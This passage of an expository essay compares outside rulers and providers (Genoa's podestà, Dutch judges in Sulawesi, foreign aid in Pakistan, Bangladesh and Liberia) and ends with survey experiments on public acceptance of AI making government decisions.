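If the result is negative, the bribe is zero. A weak podestà therefore cannot collect a large bribe, whatever A promises, and he does better to protect his salary.

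The rest is easier to explain with invented numbers. Peace is worth 50 to each clan over the coming years, including 5 this year. Sole control of the city is worth 100 to a clan and 60 to the podestà, and anyone who fights loses 10 by doing so. The podestà's post is worth 40 to him, counting the later jobs that a good record would bring. Clan A would beat clan B 65 per cent of the time, but would beat B and the podestà together only 40 per cent of the time. The podestà alone would beat A 20 per cent of the time.

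| Choice | Expected value | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks B when there is no podestà | 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55 | 50 from peace |
| The podestà fights beside B | 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14 | 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2 from A's bribe |
| B fights beside the podestà | 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20 | 0 from giving in |
| A attacks when B and the podestà would resist | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 5 − 10 = 33 | 50 from peace |

Clan A attacks if there is no podestà, but doesn't if there is one, because it can see that he would fight beside B. B would have to fight too, because if it gave in, the podestà would take A's 2 and let A have the city. B is the weaker clan, so it has even less reason to start a war.

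The arrangement depends on the podestà being militarily weak. If he had brought an army with an 80 per cent chance of beating A, A would have had to pay him 0.8 × 60 − 10 = 38 after a joint victory. Defending B could never earn him more than 40 − 10 = 30, even if he were certain to win, so he would have changed sides. The arrangement also depends on the balance between the clans. If A grew until it could beat B and the podestà together 60 per cent of the time, an attack would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 − 10 = 52 to A, and the peace would end.

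The known facts fit the model well. The podestà's force was moderate in size, and no podestà ever tried to seize Genoa. The model also improves on two older explanations. The historian Vito Vitale saw the podestà as merely a hired administrator and attributed the peace to the gains from cooperation, but the clans had gone to war under the consuls despite the same gains. Jacques Heers credited the podestà's soldiers, but that doesn't explain why a man with such soldiers never made himself dictator.

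Greif already knew the facts when he built the model, so its fit with them is weaker evidence than it seems. The explanation also depends on what the clans believed would happen if they attacked, which nobody recorded. Hedoin (2017) lists this among the standard complaints about Greif's method, along with its failure to produce testable results. Pollock, in *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?*, quotes a reviewer of Greif's book who objects that the same visible institutions could exist alongside very different beliefs and outcomes.

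Pisa is a rough comparison. It had a podestà from 1190, but by 1199 the Visconti clan, which had run the city before, controlled the office. Pisa began appointing outsiders only after a war between the Visconti and another great family in 1237. Having a podestà evidently did little to restrain a clan that could fill the post itself.

### Prosperity and collapse

In 1195 Genoa was at peace for the first time in many years. Its long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3 per cent between 1160 and 1191, and by 1314 it was worth more than 46 times as much as in 1160. These figures come from the few notaries' registers that survive, and they don't show how much of the growth was due to the podestà, the outsider hired to govern the city, rather than to peace in general or new markets. But the city did far better under the podestà than it had during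 the civil wars.

The system broke down in 1339. Greif thinks it had been undermining itself from the start. The podestà had good reason to stop one clan from crushing another but none to eliminate the clans, since his usefulness depended on their rivalry. Clans kept fortifying their houses, recruiting clients and teaching their sons to take revenge. Some asked the pope for permission to build family churches because enemies were killing each other in the public ones. Families outside the old clans grew rich from trade and formed armed factions, while existing clans absorbed other families and gave them a common surname. The balance became harder to hold as the number of armed groups increased and control of the city became more valuable. Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the two centuries after 1339.

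### Stranger-kings in Sulawesi

Anthropologists call a ruler a "stranger-king" if people regard him as coming from outside their society. Many of them explain such kings through myths that treat foreign things as divine. In *Conflict, Justice, and the Stranger-King*, the historian David Henley (2004) gives a more practical explanation, based mainly on the northern half of Sulawesi between the seventeenth and early twentieth centuries.

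Most people there lived without a state, in groups of intermarried villages that often raided each other for heads. Minahasa, in the far north, had more than 20 such groups, speaking eight languages. People relied on relatives and on exchanging gifts, so almost any local man who could judge a case owed something to one side. A Dutch governor noted in the seventeenth century that villagers took even minor disputes to another village to avoid bias. But nearby villages had marriages and old feuds of their own, so a complete foreigner was better still. A missionary in the centre of the island wrote that its people did not expect impartiality from human beings and would have found it superhuman.

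The Dutch East India Company filled this role with few soldiers. In 1769 it governed all of Minahasa with 47 people, including four schoolmasters and a surgeon. By 1821 the Dutch colonial government had replaced the Company, and its garrison in Gorontalo, a trading state further west, had 13 men. According to a 1686 report, petty kings from the Sangir islands often sailed some 200 kilometres to the Dutch fort at Manado to have their disputes settled. Officials complained about how many trivial cases people brought them.

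Henley notes that most of the local leaders who first invited the Dutch wanted an ally in a war. The demand for judges appeared once the Dutch had arrived. The Dutch were not especially good judges, since they often failed to understand the cases and relied on interpreters. Henley suggests that even this may have helped, because a judge who knows nothing about a family can't rig the verdict in its favour and so is impartial in the way a lottery is.

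The best evidence that kinship mattered is what happened when the Company tried to save money by having local chiefs judge disputes on its behalf. Three times in the eighteenth century it gave a Minahasan chief special powers to do this. Each chief used them to favour his own relatives, and the worst wars of the period followed. The chiefs had Dutch backing, as the Dutch judges did, and knew local custom much better, but unlike the judges they had local relatives.

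Envy may be part of the explanation, along with bias. Henley and Caldwell, in *Kings and Covenants* (2008), add that people envied a local man whom the Dutch had raised above his equals, since any of them could have had his place, but were less inclined to compare themselves with a foreigner. So the chiefs might have provoked a war even if they had judged fairly.

Spain had earlier lost Minahasa in a similar way, according to local oral history that a Dutch writer published in 1862. A woman from the Tondano area persuaded her partner, the Spanish leader, to make her son king of all Minahasa. The neighbouring Tombulu rejected him, went to war and asked the Dutch for help. The Minahasans drove the Spanish out in 1657. If the story is accurate, the Spanish leader lost his standing as an outsider once he had a local family.

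Henley finds the same preference elsewhere. In Uganda, neighbours of the Alur sometimes asked Alur chiefs for a son to rule them and settle their quarrels. Ifugao people in the mountains of the northern Philippines told a later researcher that American officials had made good decisions because they had no kin there.

### Contracts with a king

Many of Sulawesi's own kingdoms bound their rulers by contract. Henley and Caldwell describe councils of nobles that chose the king and could dismiss him. In Wajoq, a kingdom of the Bugis people in the south-west, 40 electors chose the ruler, and an inner council of six could depose him. Gorontalo's council could fine its king or remove him. In Pammana, a satellite of Wajoq, a written text set out the taxes and labour that people owed the crown, guaranteed free subjects the right to travel and trade, and warned the ruler against using his power arbitrarily.

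The ceremonies for installing a king included an explicit threat. In Banggai, off the east coast, a judge held a staff over the new king's head and told him that he would die quickly if he ignored the rules of the ancestors. In Buton, a sultanate in the south-east, officials displayed the cord they would use to strangle the new sultan if he "did not prove satisfactory". One ruler is said to have been strangled with it in the seventeenth century.

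Nobles more often settled for removing a king. In 1593 the nobles of Gowa exiled their king after two years because he had executed innocent people and frightened off foreign traders. Bone's nobles deposed kings in 1720 and 1724. The nobles could enforce the contract because the king had only a few more armed followers than they did.

Unlike Genoa's contracts, those in Sulawesi set no fixed term for the ruler. A king who behaved well could expect to rule for life, with a good chance of passing the throne to a child. Henley and Caldwell think this encouraged him to look after things that take years to grow, such as the sago palms that fed people when the rice failed. A ruler with a year left might have been tempted to sell them. Genoa accepted the risk of such abuses and relied on auditors to catch them.

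But the best-documented removals are of Bugis kings, whom the nobles had usually known since they were babies. These kings counted as outsiders only because their families claimed descent from a white-blooded being who had come down from heaven. The Dutch were real foreigners, but Henley and Caldwell admit that people had no reliable way to dismiss them. Even the revolt against the Spanish probably succeeded only because the Dutch had promised protection. Buton and Gorontalo come closest to having foreign rulers who could be removed. Their councils could remove the ruler, and their royal families traced their origins abroad, but those families had lived there for generations. So Sulawesi offers good evidence that people wanted foreign judges and that they could remove kings, but little evidence that they could remove a ruler who was really foreign.

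### What the sources may hide

Nearly everything known about Dutch justice in Sulawesi comes from the Dutch. Officials who reported that people flocked to them for their fairness were also giving their superiors a reason to keep funding their posts. Henley himself calls one such account smug. Schrauwers (1997), in *Houses, Hierarchy, Headhunting and Exchange*, points out that most local records come from royal courts and show how the elite saw events. Villagers who lost cases before the Dutch commander at Manado left no record of their views.

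Schrauwers also thinks that rulers created some of the disorder that made them useful. The lowland kingdom of Luwu' had its vassals punish one another for disobedience, and he accuses the Dutch of dividing people in order to rule them. In Mori, in central Sulawesi, the king offered to mediate every quarrel. If only one side agreed, he fought for that side, which made him more like a Medellín combo (a street gang) than an impartial court.

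Henley replies that the Dutch would have preferred a united Minahasa. One official complained in 1744 that he had to plead with 20 chiefs over every trivial matter. Very similar feuds existed in parts of the northern Philippines where no outside power interfered. This answer is reasonable for Minahasa, where fighting disrupted the rice supplies the Company wanted, but weaker for kings who gained from their vassals' quarrels.

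The small garrisons can also make Dutch rule look less dependent on force than it was. In 1661 the Dutch crushed a revolt in Tondano with 65 soldiers and many Minahasan allies. They put down another in 1808 and 1809, and conquered central Sulawesi between 1905 and 1907. A few soldiers can control a large population if people remember what happened to the last rebels. Gibson (2008) similarly criticises Henley's list of what kings were for because it leaves out their role in organising violence and redirecting it from internal feuds towards outsiders. He also thinks a king's sacred role probably came before his role as a judge.

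Henley doesn't deny the violence, but he argues that people wanted the Dutch to be able to use force, because a man could safely give up revenge only if someone would restrain his enemies too. That is plausible, but it makes willing acceptance hard to tell from fear. A village that stopped fighting after a Dutch victory might have welcomed the peace, feared the soldiers, or both.

### Strangers who became relatives

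People often spoke of their foreign rulers as family. In Gorontalo, whose kings descended from Bugis immigrants, older lineages addressed the king in ceremonies as a child or grandchild. In Buton, the nobles who elected the sultan spoke of him as a baby they had to feed with their wisdom. According to the oral history of the expulsion of the Spanish, the Tombulu chiefs accepted the Dutch Company as their "mother and father".

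The habit of turning to outsiders has survived into recent times. In East Timorese tradition, foreign rulers descend from an exiled brother of the first ancestors. When United Nations observers arrived in 1999, many Timorese saw them as the younger brother returning from abroad to end the violence, according to research that Henley cites.

These rulers did have some identity legitimacy, because their subjects cast them as children, parents or lost brothers, or gave them ancestors in heaven. Henley and Caldwell suggest a practical reason for some of these stories. Few adults envy a baby, so calling the king one made his privileges easier to bear. Henley similarly suspects that people called Dutch verdicts oracles partly because fairness seemed divine to them. If so, the judging came first and led to the sacred status, whereas Gibson argues the reverse. We can't tell from the surviving evidence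 which of them is right.

The invented relationships did not have the same effect as real ones, because a king whom people call their grandchild has no actual cousins among them to promote. The Spanish leader's partner, however, did have a son.

### Acceptance without much loyalty

Henley writes that foreign rulers were "seldom loved", and most of the evidence supports him. The clearest evidence is that people sold elsewhere when someone else offered more. In the early nineteenth century the Dutch paid about two-thirds of the market price for gold and coffee, and claimed a monopoly on Gorontalo's gold. In 1846 an observer estimated that Bugis traders were smuggling three times as much of that gold to Singapore as the Dutch received. Yet this competition never seriously threatened Dutch political authority there. The Gorontalese seem to have wanted the Dutch to settle their disputes but to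 have felt no duty to sell them gold.

Some episodes look more like devotion. In 1804 an official described the Minahasans as "very much attached" to the Company. Minahasans also fought on the Dutch side in both Tondano wars, but there they were fighting old rivals. When the Company came to withdraw its unprofitable garrison from Parigi in 1795, the inhabitants were determined to stop it. Angry chiefs detained the commander and two of his soldiers, who were never seen again. The inhabitants clearly valued something about the garrison, perhaps its protection or its guns, but kidnapping its commander doesn't suggest affection.

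Genoa's rules made personal loyalty to the podestà almost impossible, because they kept him from making friends and made him leave after a year. People could still have become attached to the office. The Genoese did risk the emperor's anger in 1194 for the right to fill it, though they may have cared more about their independence. Easton thought that long experience of an authority could produce support that outlasts its failures. But Greif finds that after nearly 150 years of the podestà system, the Genoese still identified with their clans more than with the city. The podestà's authority failed when the balance between the armed groups broke down.

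These outsiders had procedural legitimacy, along with some performance legitimacy from the peace they kept. People let them decide disputes and often obeyed the result. Accepting a ruling is a stronger commitment than using a service, because the loser of a case has to give something up, but a weaker one than standing by a ruler who is losing.

### What made a stranger safe to accept

The Genoese wanted a ruler they could punish as well as one with no local kin. People who now argue that an AI official would be fair because it has no relatives rely only on the second condition. The clans could kill the ruler if he tried to become a tyrant, since he had too few soldiers to protect him. He could return to his home city and continue his career there or elsewhere, so he had less reason to try to stay in power in Genoa. His pay depended on the state of the city when he left, and he could not leave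 until the auditors had finished with him. Even a poor choice would be out of office in a year.

These safeguards depended on each other. A podestà with a large enough army could have ignored an audit, and one who planned to stay would not have worried about losing his next job. Greif's model focuses mainly on his pay and military weakness, and less on his home city, although the rules against marriage and property suggest that the Genoese thought it important to keep him an outsider.

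Henley's more general rule is that rival groups accept an outsider more readily the more impartial he seems. An outsider with very little force may still be useful as a mediator, but one with a great deal has to seem very fair before people will risk letting him in. Henley presents this as a rough scheme and hasn't tested it against a set of cases, but it explains why the early Dutch were acceptable without a contract like the podestà's, since they were too few to interfere much beyond settling disputes.

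That protection lasted only while the Dutch were weak. When a Dutch officer died or went home, the Company sent another, and no council in Minahasa could dismiss the Company. After the Tondano War of 1808 and 1809, the colonial government no longer faced serious resistance there. By the middle of the century it was making 100,000 Minahasans spend up to half their working time growing coffee and building roads.

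## Pakistan after the 2005 earthquake: trust in foreigners who brought aid

In October 2005, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in northern Pakistan killed about 74,000 people and left 2.8 million homeless, weeks before the Himalayan winter. American helicopters, UN agencies and charities from around the world brought food, shelter and doctors into valleys that had never seen so many foreigners at once. Unlike the Dutch in Sulawesi, these foreigners gave no orders, and their relief operations were over by the following April. Most of them were neither related to the people they helped nor of the same faith, so any credit they got was for what they did.

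The foreigners who brought aid got credit for it, and the credit lasted at least four years. But people came to trust the foreigners' honesty, which is very different from accepting their authority.

### Distance from the fault as a natural experiment

As with the Taliban courts, simply comparing places that got help with places that didn't would be misleading, because foreigners may have gone where people already trusted them. For example, foreign organisations came under pressure to stay out of Kohistan district because people there didn't want help from non-Muslims.

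Andrabi and Das (2010), in *In Aid We Trust*, avoided this problem by using a natural experiment, a situation in which chance sorts people into groups as a lottery would. The region has close to 50 active faults, and geologists can't predict which will slip next, so nobody had chosen a home by its distance from the fault that caused this earthquake. Until the earthquake, people near that fault should have been much like people 30 kilometres away.

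The available records support this. In the 1998 census, a village's distance from the fault was unrelated to its literacy, housing or water supply. Of the 11 characteristics that households recalled, only one differed with distance. Homes further away were less likely to have had electricity, which could be chance. Andrabi and Das had no survey of what people thought of foreigners before the earthquake, so they had to assume that those opinions didn't vary with distance either.

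The damage was worst near the fault. Right beside it, more than 80 per cent of households lost their homes, compared with 40 per cent at 20 kilometres. In 2009 interviewers visited every household in 126 randomly chosen villages, more than 28,000 in all, and asked who had come to help after the earthquake. Seventy-three per cent of households mentioned the Pakistani army, which led the relief effort, and more than 40 per cent mentioned at least one foreign group, counting the UN and foreign Islamic charities. Foreign help was more common where the damage was worse. In villages 10 kilometres nearer the fault, the share of households reporting it was about 8 percentage points higher.

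The foreigners had little competition from Islamist militants, who could appeal to a shared religion. Journalists had reported that militants were winning people over with relief work, but only 268 households named the best known group, Lashkar-e-Taiba, and 161 of those households were in one village.

### A dropped banknote

Interviewers then returned to a tenth of the households and questioned 4,670 people. They asked each person to imagine dropping a 1,000-rupee note in the street without noticing, and to say whether someone walking behind who picked it up would return it. Respondents answered for nine groups, ranging from their extended family to Europeans and Americans. The standard survey question is whether people can be trusted or you need to be careful, so a timid person may say you need to be careful even if he thinks others are honest. The banknote question avoids this problem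 because respondents don't have to decide whether to take a risk.

About 47 per cent thought a foreigner would return the note, but 25 per cent thought someone from their own village would. The share who trusted foreigners was about 60 per cent beside the fault, 45 per cent 20 kilometres away and 30 per cent 40 kilometres away. The table shows how trust changed after allowing for terrain, district, wealth, education and sex.

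| Who picks up the note | Change in trust for each 10 km nearer the fault |
|---|---|
| Own village, extended family, clan or region | none |
| Pakistanis from other regions | +7 points |
| Muslim foreigners | +6 points |
| Foreigners in general | +6 points |
| Europeans and Americans | +5 points |

People did not come to trust their neighbours more, so living through the disaster did not simply make them more trusting. Trust in Muslim foreigners rose about as much as trust in Europeans and Americans, so sharing a religion seems to have made little difference. Trust rose most in Pakistanis from elsewhere, who had also come in large numbers, many of them as soldiers. People seem to have given credit to whoever came from outside. In the Afghan survey by Lyall, Blair and Imai, foreigners lost more support than the Taliban when they did harm, but in Pakistan they gained nearly as much trust as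 fellow citizens when they helped.

### Other explanations for the pattern

An earthquake might change how cautious people are, and cautious people tend to trust less, so Andrabi and Das asked respondents to choose between imaginary gambles. Controlling for these choices did not change the results, although 975 people refused to play, some because Islam forbids gambling. People who like foreigners might also remember their visits better, so interviewers showed a photograph of a Chinook, an American helicopter with two rotors, and asked whether one had landed in the village. The answers matched the reports of foreign help.

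Foreign help in a village strongly predicted trust in foreigners there, but Pakistani help didn't. This suggests that people weren't just responding to help in general. Villages near the fault got more help from everybody, so that was a possible explanation. The evidence against it is limited, though, because the army went almost everywhere, and Pakistani help therefore varied too little between villages to explain much.

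Wealth is harder to rule out as an explanation. A villager may expect a foreigner to return the 1,000-rupee note because he can easily do without it, and expect a poor neighbour to keep it. By 2009 households near the fault were spending as much as those further away, so people near the fault had no special reason to think their neighbours needy. But Andrabi and Das concede that meeting foreigners may have taught people how rich foreigners are. People would then be more likely to expect a foreigner to return the note, without liking foreigners any better.

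Another survey question avoids this problem, but its result is weaker. Interviewers asked whether people's opinion of each group's "helpfulness and kindness" had improved since the earthquake. For foreigners, living nearer the fault made no significant difference. Perhaps opinions of their kindness had improved everywhere, since people further away also knew about the relief effort. Only two of the paper's three measures therefore clearly show better attitudes near the fault, although its abstract cites all three. The second of these two is a general question about whether people of different religions, nationalities and races can work together, and agreement rose by 3 points for every 10 kilometres closer to the fault.

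The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a plain comparison, trust in foreigners was 37 points higher in a village where every household reported foreign help than in one where none did. Andrabi and Das also estimate the effect using distance from the fault line, which gives 70 to 80 points. This larger estimate is roughly the 6-point rise in trust divided by the 8-point rise in foreign help (6 ÷ 8 = 0.75). It is correct only if living near the fault changed people's relative trust in foreigners solely through foreign help. If living there also taught people to think well of outsiders in general, the estimate is too high.

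### Four years later

The goodwill that cash created in Kandahar disappeared within eight months, so it is remarkable that the difference in trust in Pakistan was still large after four years. By then American drones were attacking targets in the country, and newspapers were covering the attacks heavily. The difference may have lasted partly because people believed the foreigners had come to help and not for political or religious ends, as participants said almost unanimously in focus groups that the researcher Andrew Wilder held in the earthquake zone. But Andrabi and Das measured trust only once, so the gap might have been much larger in 2006 and shrinking ever since. The published version, *In Aid We Trust* (2017), still describes the change as durable.

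In Pakistan as a whole, goodwill towards the United States faded much sooner. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, approval of the United States reached 46 per cent just after the earthquake and fell to 26 per cent within six months. By June 2010, 68 per cent of Pakistanis had an unfavourable view of the country. These polls were about a government, whereas the banknote question was about individual people, so a villager could trust an American nurse and detest American policy without contradiction. Andrabi and Das say they can't tell whether the trust they found led to any support for Western policies.

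The villagers also probably didn't want foreigners to govern them, even though they thought foreigners more honest than their neighbours. The relief workers had an easier task than a government does, because they didn't have to tell any family that its house didn't qualify for compensation. They left before the Pakistani authorities began rebuilding, when teams that each included a villager decided which families would get the money. Andrabi and Das mention reports of people jostling over it.

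### American clinics in Bangladesh

Dietrich, Mahmud and Winters (2015), in *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy*, came closer to asking about authority. In 2014 they surveyed 2,294 people across Bangladesh and showed each a one-minute video about the Smiling Sun Clinics, a charitable network that the United States had long helped to fund. Some people, chosen at random, saw the clinics' own logo, and the others saw the logo of USAID, the American government's aid agency, with the words "From the American People" in Bangla. After asking who paid for the clinics, interviewers told the second group that the United States had given about $57 million.

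| | Clinic logo only | USAID logo and information |
|---|---|---|
| Named the US as main funder, before being told | 11% | 24% |
| View of US influence on Bangladesh (−1 bad, 1 good) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Would ask the US to fund the clinics in future | 52% | 65% |
| Would put more trade with the US ahead of finding other partners | 16% | 17% |
| Would choose the US to command Bangladeshi peacekeepers | 3% | 2% |

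Most people who had just watched the American logo for a minute still didn't know who funded the clinics, so they couldn't give the United States credit for them. Even among those who had used the clinics, or had family or friends who had, only 40 per cent named the United States after seeing the logo. In Pakistan, villagers met the foreigners in person, which probably taught them more than a logo could.

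Learning about the funding improved opinions of the United States only slightly, perhaps because they were already very good. The last row is more relevant here. Among people who expressed a preference, about two-thirds of the informed group wanted American money for their clinics, but hardly anyone wanted an American officer commanding Bangladeshi soldiers on UN missions. The most popular choice was Malaysia, another mainly Muslim country, with 57 per cent. Dietrich and colleagues didn't ask why, so faith is only one possible reason, and choosing Malaysia from a list of nine countries doesn't mean rejecting American command outright. Still, learning about the funding didn't make people more likely to choose an American commander, even though they wanted American help and thought well of American influence.

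Bangladesh's local governments got some of the credit too. People who learned of the American money expressed more confidence in local government, though not in national government, and thought politicians were less corrupt. The gain in confidence was largest among those with a connection to the clinics, at 0.26 on a three-point scale. Dietrich and colleagues think these people credited their local officials with attracting a foreign donor. In a companion paper, *Aiding the virtuous circle*, Winters, Dietrich and Mahmud similarly argue that people take aid as a sign of their government's competence, especially if they otherwise think it is corrupt.

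This credit can depend on people mistakenly believing that their government was responsible for the aid. Dietrich and colleagues describe a field experiment by Raymond Guiteras and Mushfiq Mobarak in rural Bangladesh, where subsidies for latrines and other sanitation raised support for local government. Support returned to its original level when people learned that a charity had paid and that their local government had done nothing to obtain the money. In an earlier experiment in India, Dietrich and Winters (2015, *Foreign Aid and Government Legitimacy*) found that telling people an HIV programme had foreign funding did not change their opinion of their own government.

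### Paying taxes in Liberia

Critics of aid have long worried that people who get their roads and hospitals from abroad will see no reason to pay taxes at home. The Secure Livelihoods surveys found little sign that it mattered who ran a service, except for water, but they didn't measure whether people would pay taxes. In *China and the African State*, Blair and Roessler (2016) measured this in Liberia, one of the most aid-dependent countries in the world, with funding from USAID. They surveyed 193 people in the city of Gbarnga and 18 in each of 36 rural towns and villages, asking them which Chinese or American projects they knew of, had used or had worked on.

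They also read people one of three short descriptions, chosen at random, of how the Liberian government, China or the United States provided public services. A fourth group heard no description. The descriptions mentioned bad roads, ill-treated workers and stolen money as well as new hospitals. Respondents then said whether Liberians had a duty to pay their taxes, which is about as direct as survey questions on a state's right to rule get.

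Separate participants in Gbarnga heard the same descriptions and then played a game for money. In each of ten rounds, a player received up to 200 Liberian dollars (about $2), reported this income anonymously, and paid 25 per cent of the reported amount in tax. On average, one player in ten faced an audit, and anyone caught hiding income paid a fine of 100. A player with 200 who reported all of it therefore paid 50, while one who reported nothing lost an average of 10 (0.1 × 100). Honest reporting cost such a player an extra 40 a round on average, a small but real amount of money.

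Hearing about foreign aid did not detectably change people's sense of duty or what they paid. The difference between players who heard about China and those who heard nothing was very small. *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy* (Blair and Roessler, 2021) estimates that detecting it would have taken about 32,000 players, more than half the population of Gbarnga. The true effect could still be larger, since chance can hide a real difference. The descriptions also mixed praise with criticism, and the two may have cancelled out.

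Liberians with more exposure to Chinese projects thought better of Chinese donors and investors, though people who like China may also be more likely to remember using its roads. Opinions of the government were mostly no better or worse. The 2016 paper found that people who lived near Chinese projects were less satisfied with Liberia's democracy. The later version accounted for how donors choose their sites by including planned projects as well as finished ones, and found that Chinese aid was associated with better opinions of both the government and the country's democracy. The same article also covers survey data from six African countries, and *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy* concludes that aid does little to harm a state's legitimacy and may help it.

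There were exceptions. Rural Liberians who had voted for the opposition felt less obliged to pay taxes after hearing about American aid, perhaps because they thought the president too close to the United States. Blair and Roessler hadn't planned that comparison and treat it cautiously. In 2013 striking workers at a Chinese-run iron mine blocked the railway and complained of "modern slavery". They blamed the Liberian government as well as the company, because the government had signed the contract.

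Belmonte, Bove and Di Salvatore (2025) call the evidence on aid and state legitimacy mixed at best, and suggest that studies err by grouping different kinds of aid together. The results are more positive for the donor's reputation. Good Authority's *Ending US foreign aid hurts far more than aid programs* concludes that aid generally wins goodwill, although research in Afghanistan found no such link.

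None of these studies tested whether people would obey a foreign donor or sacrifice anything for one. The tax game did measure a sacrifice, but it was for Liberia's own government.

### After the Americans stopped paying

In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID and cancelled most of its programmes. A failure like this shows whether people were loyal or only satisfied, and surveys have begun to show how they reacted. Africa Confidential, a newsletter, reports that 53 per cent of Africans in the Afrobarometer surveys thought American influence on their country was positive, compared with 60 per cent for China. It suggests that the suspension of aid may partly explain a fall in America's standing. Afrobarometer's *South Africans endorse open trade and greater African voice in international affairs* (2025) reports that more South Africans still viewed American influence positively than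 negatively.

Arab Barometer's *Trump’s Aid Cuts Sever Stalwart of U.S. Soft Power* (2025) reports that between 40 and 50 per cent of people in most of the Arab countries it surveyed in the early 2020s viewed the United States favourably. Much of that support disappeared in the 17 months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, while the United States was still providing aid. Years of aid evidently didn't protect the donor's reputation when people objected to its foreign policy.

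The largest survey on the cuts is Pew Research Center's *What do people in middle-income countries think about cuts to U.S. humanitarian aid* (2026), which polled 20,888 adults in 16 countries that had each lost more than three-quarters of their American aid. In Bangladesh, 40 per cent expected the end of most humanitarian programmes to harm their country, and 20 per cent expected it to help. In Pakistan, which had lost 96 per cent of its aid, 32 per cent expected harm and 35 per cent expected no effect. Pew did not ask whether people still trusted Americans, and because it surveyed the general public, many respondents had probably never met an aid worker.

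A study in *Science* found that after the cuts to USAID, the likelihood of conflict rose by 6.5 per cent in regions that had received its support, and protests and riots by 10 per cent, according to Politis' *A Year After USAID's Closure, Americans Still Back Foreign Aid*. The researchers caution that this is the effect of a sudden disruption and doesn't prove that more aid brings peace, according to AM 590 The Answer's *A surge in violence followed Trump's cuts to USAID programs in Africa*. The unrest shows how much these places depended on the aid, but it isn't evidence of loyalty to the donor.

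## Survey experiments on AI in government: who has a say, how it decides, what it achieves

The providers in the cases so far were all groups of people. There is little comparable experience with AI in government, so researchers mostly rely on surveys. They describe a decision that respondents don't have to obey, vary whether officials or an AI system makes it, and ask respondents what they think of it.

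### An EU budget set by an algorithm

One early experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), covered all three dimensions of legitimacy that scholars of the European Union use: input (who has a say), throughput (how the process works) and output (what it achieves). In April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, Starke and Lünich recruited 572 people in Germany from a panel of unpaid volunteers.

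Each person read a short text about the EU's annual budget of about €160 billion. One group read that politicians in the EU's institutions negotiate and pass the budget, as they really do. A second group read that an algorithm would set it alone, and a third read that an algorithm would propose it and politicians would then pass it. The second and third groups also read that their arrangement was only a possibility. Everyone saw the same pie chart of how the EU divides the money.

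Respondents then rated statements from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree). The statements about input were that all citizens could take part in the decision, and that people like the respondent could voice an opinion and influence the result. For throughput, respondents rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, Starke and Lünich asked both whether the process would achieve four of the EU's goals, such as protecting the environment, and whether respondents accepted the decision, agreed with it and were satisfied with it.

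The table shows how far each arrangement scored above or below the one with politicians alone, with p-values in brackets.

| | Algorithm alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.49 (<0.001) | −0.26 (0.011) |
| Throughput | −0.35 (<0.001) | −0.07 (0.481) |
| Output: achieves its goals | −0.22 (0.014) | −0.08 (0.383) |
| Output: decision acceptable | −0.35 (<0.001) | +0.03 (0.809) |

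The difference is largest, and least surprising, on the input measure. People who have just read that an algorithm decides alone can hardly agree that people like them influence the decision, so the result partly shows that they had read the text. EU politicians also scored low on this measure, averaging 1.90 out of 5.

People thought the budget would achieve less if an algorithm had set it, even though the budget was identical in all three groups. Starke and Lünich had predicted the opposite, because people often think of computers as objective and accurate. The finding suggests that people's view of results depends on who produced them, which is a problem for any provider that hopes to gain acceptance through results. But the respondents had only a plan to judge, and it is much harder to tell whether a budget will make Europe more competitive than whether a tap works.

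The politicians' approval removed most of the penalty, except on input. Yet respondents still saw the mixed process as highly automated, rating it 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for the algorithm alone. Starke and Lünich suggest that people accepted the mixed process because politicians could change or overrule the proposal. The experiment didn't test this, and a politician who signs whatever the algorithm proposes might have reassured people just as well.

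The sample was also unusual. About 59 per cent had been through higher education, and in a poll from the same year Germans were keener than the average European on letting algorithms make political decisions.

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) repeated part of the experiment with a larger sample and a more realistic task. They asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind farms, a job for which German researchers have been developing an AI system. They compared officials working alone with officials helped by AI, but did not test AI working alone. Officials alone again scored slightly higher on input, and there was no detectable difference in throughput or output. Some respondents also read that the country's energy supply was a matter of national security, but this did not make them noticeably more willing to accept AI. The team submitted the paper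 in January 2024, so despite its 2026 date it doesn't show what Germans think now.

### Whether good results make up for the lack of a say

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) surveyed 1,201 people in Britain and told them that the AI worked well, which neither German experiment did. Each person read three descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some versions described how human officials do the job now. Others described an AI system doing it and stressed the advantages. The rest listed the same advantages but added a warning about one of three problems: the government would lose the human expertise to manage without AI, people could not fully contest its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

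After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government to act in citizens' interests and to make quick and good decisions. They also said whether they thought the country was losing control over important decisions and whether "anonymous forces" were deciding things that affected their lives.

Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. So good performance won approval but didn't reassure people about who was in charge. When respondents who read about the same benefits also read any of the three warnings, the feeling of lost control rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below the level for human officials. Around two-thirds of these respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

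Wuttke and colleagues fear "failure by success", in which a government adopts AI because it works, uses it more widely, and loses public trust as people learn about the drawbacks. That may happen, but the experiment only shows how people react when told about a drawback. People who lived with such a system for years might get used to it, or find that their appeals worked well.

The comparison was also rather unfair to AI, because no version of the text warned about human officials, who can be just as difficult to challenge, as a man in Sri Lanka told the Secure Livelihoods researchers. A text that takes half a minute to read moved people's trust in the whole national government by half a point. Trust that shifts so easily is probably closer to what Easton called specific support than to a settled belief in a right to rule.

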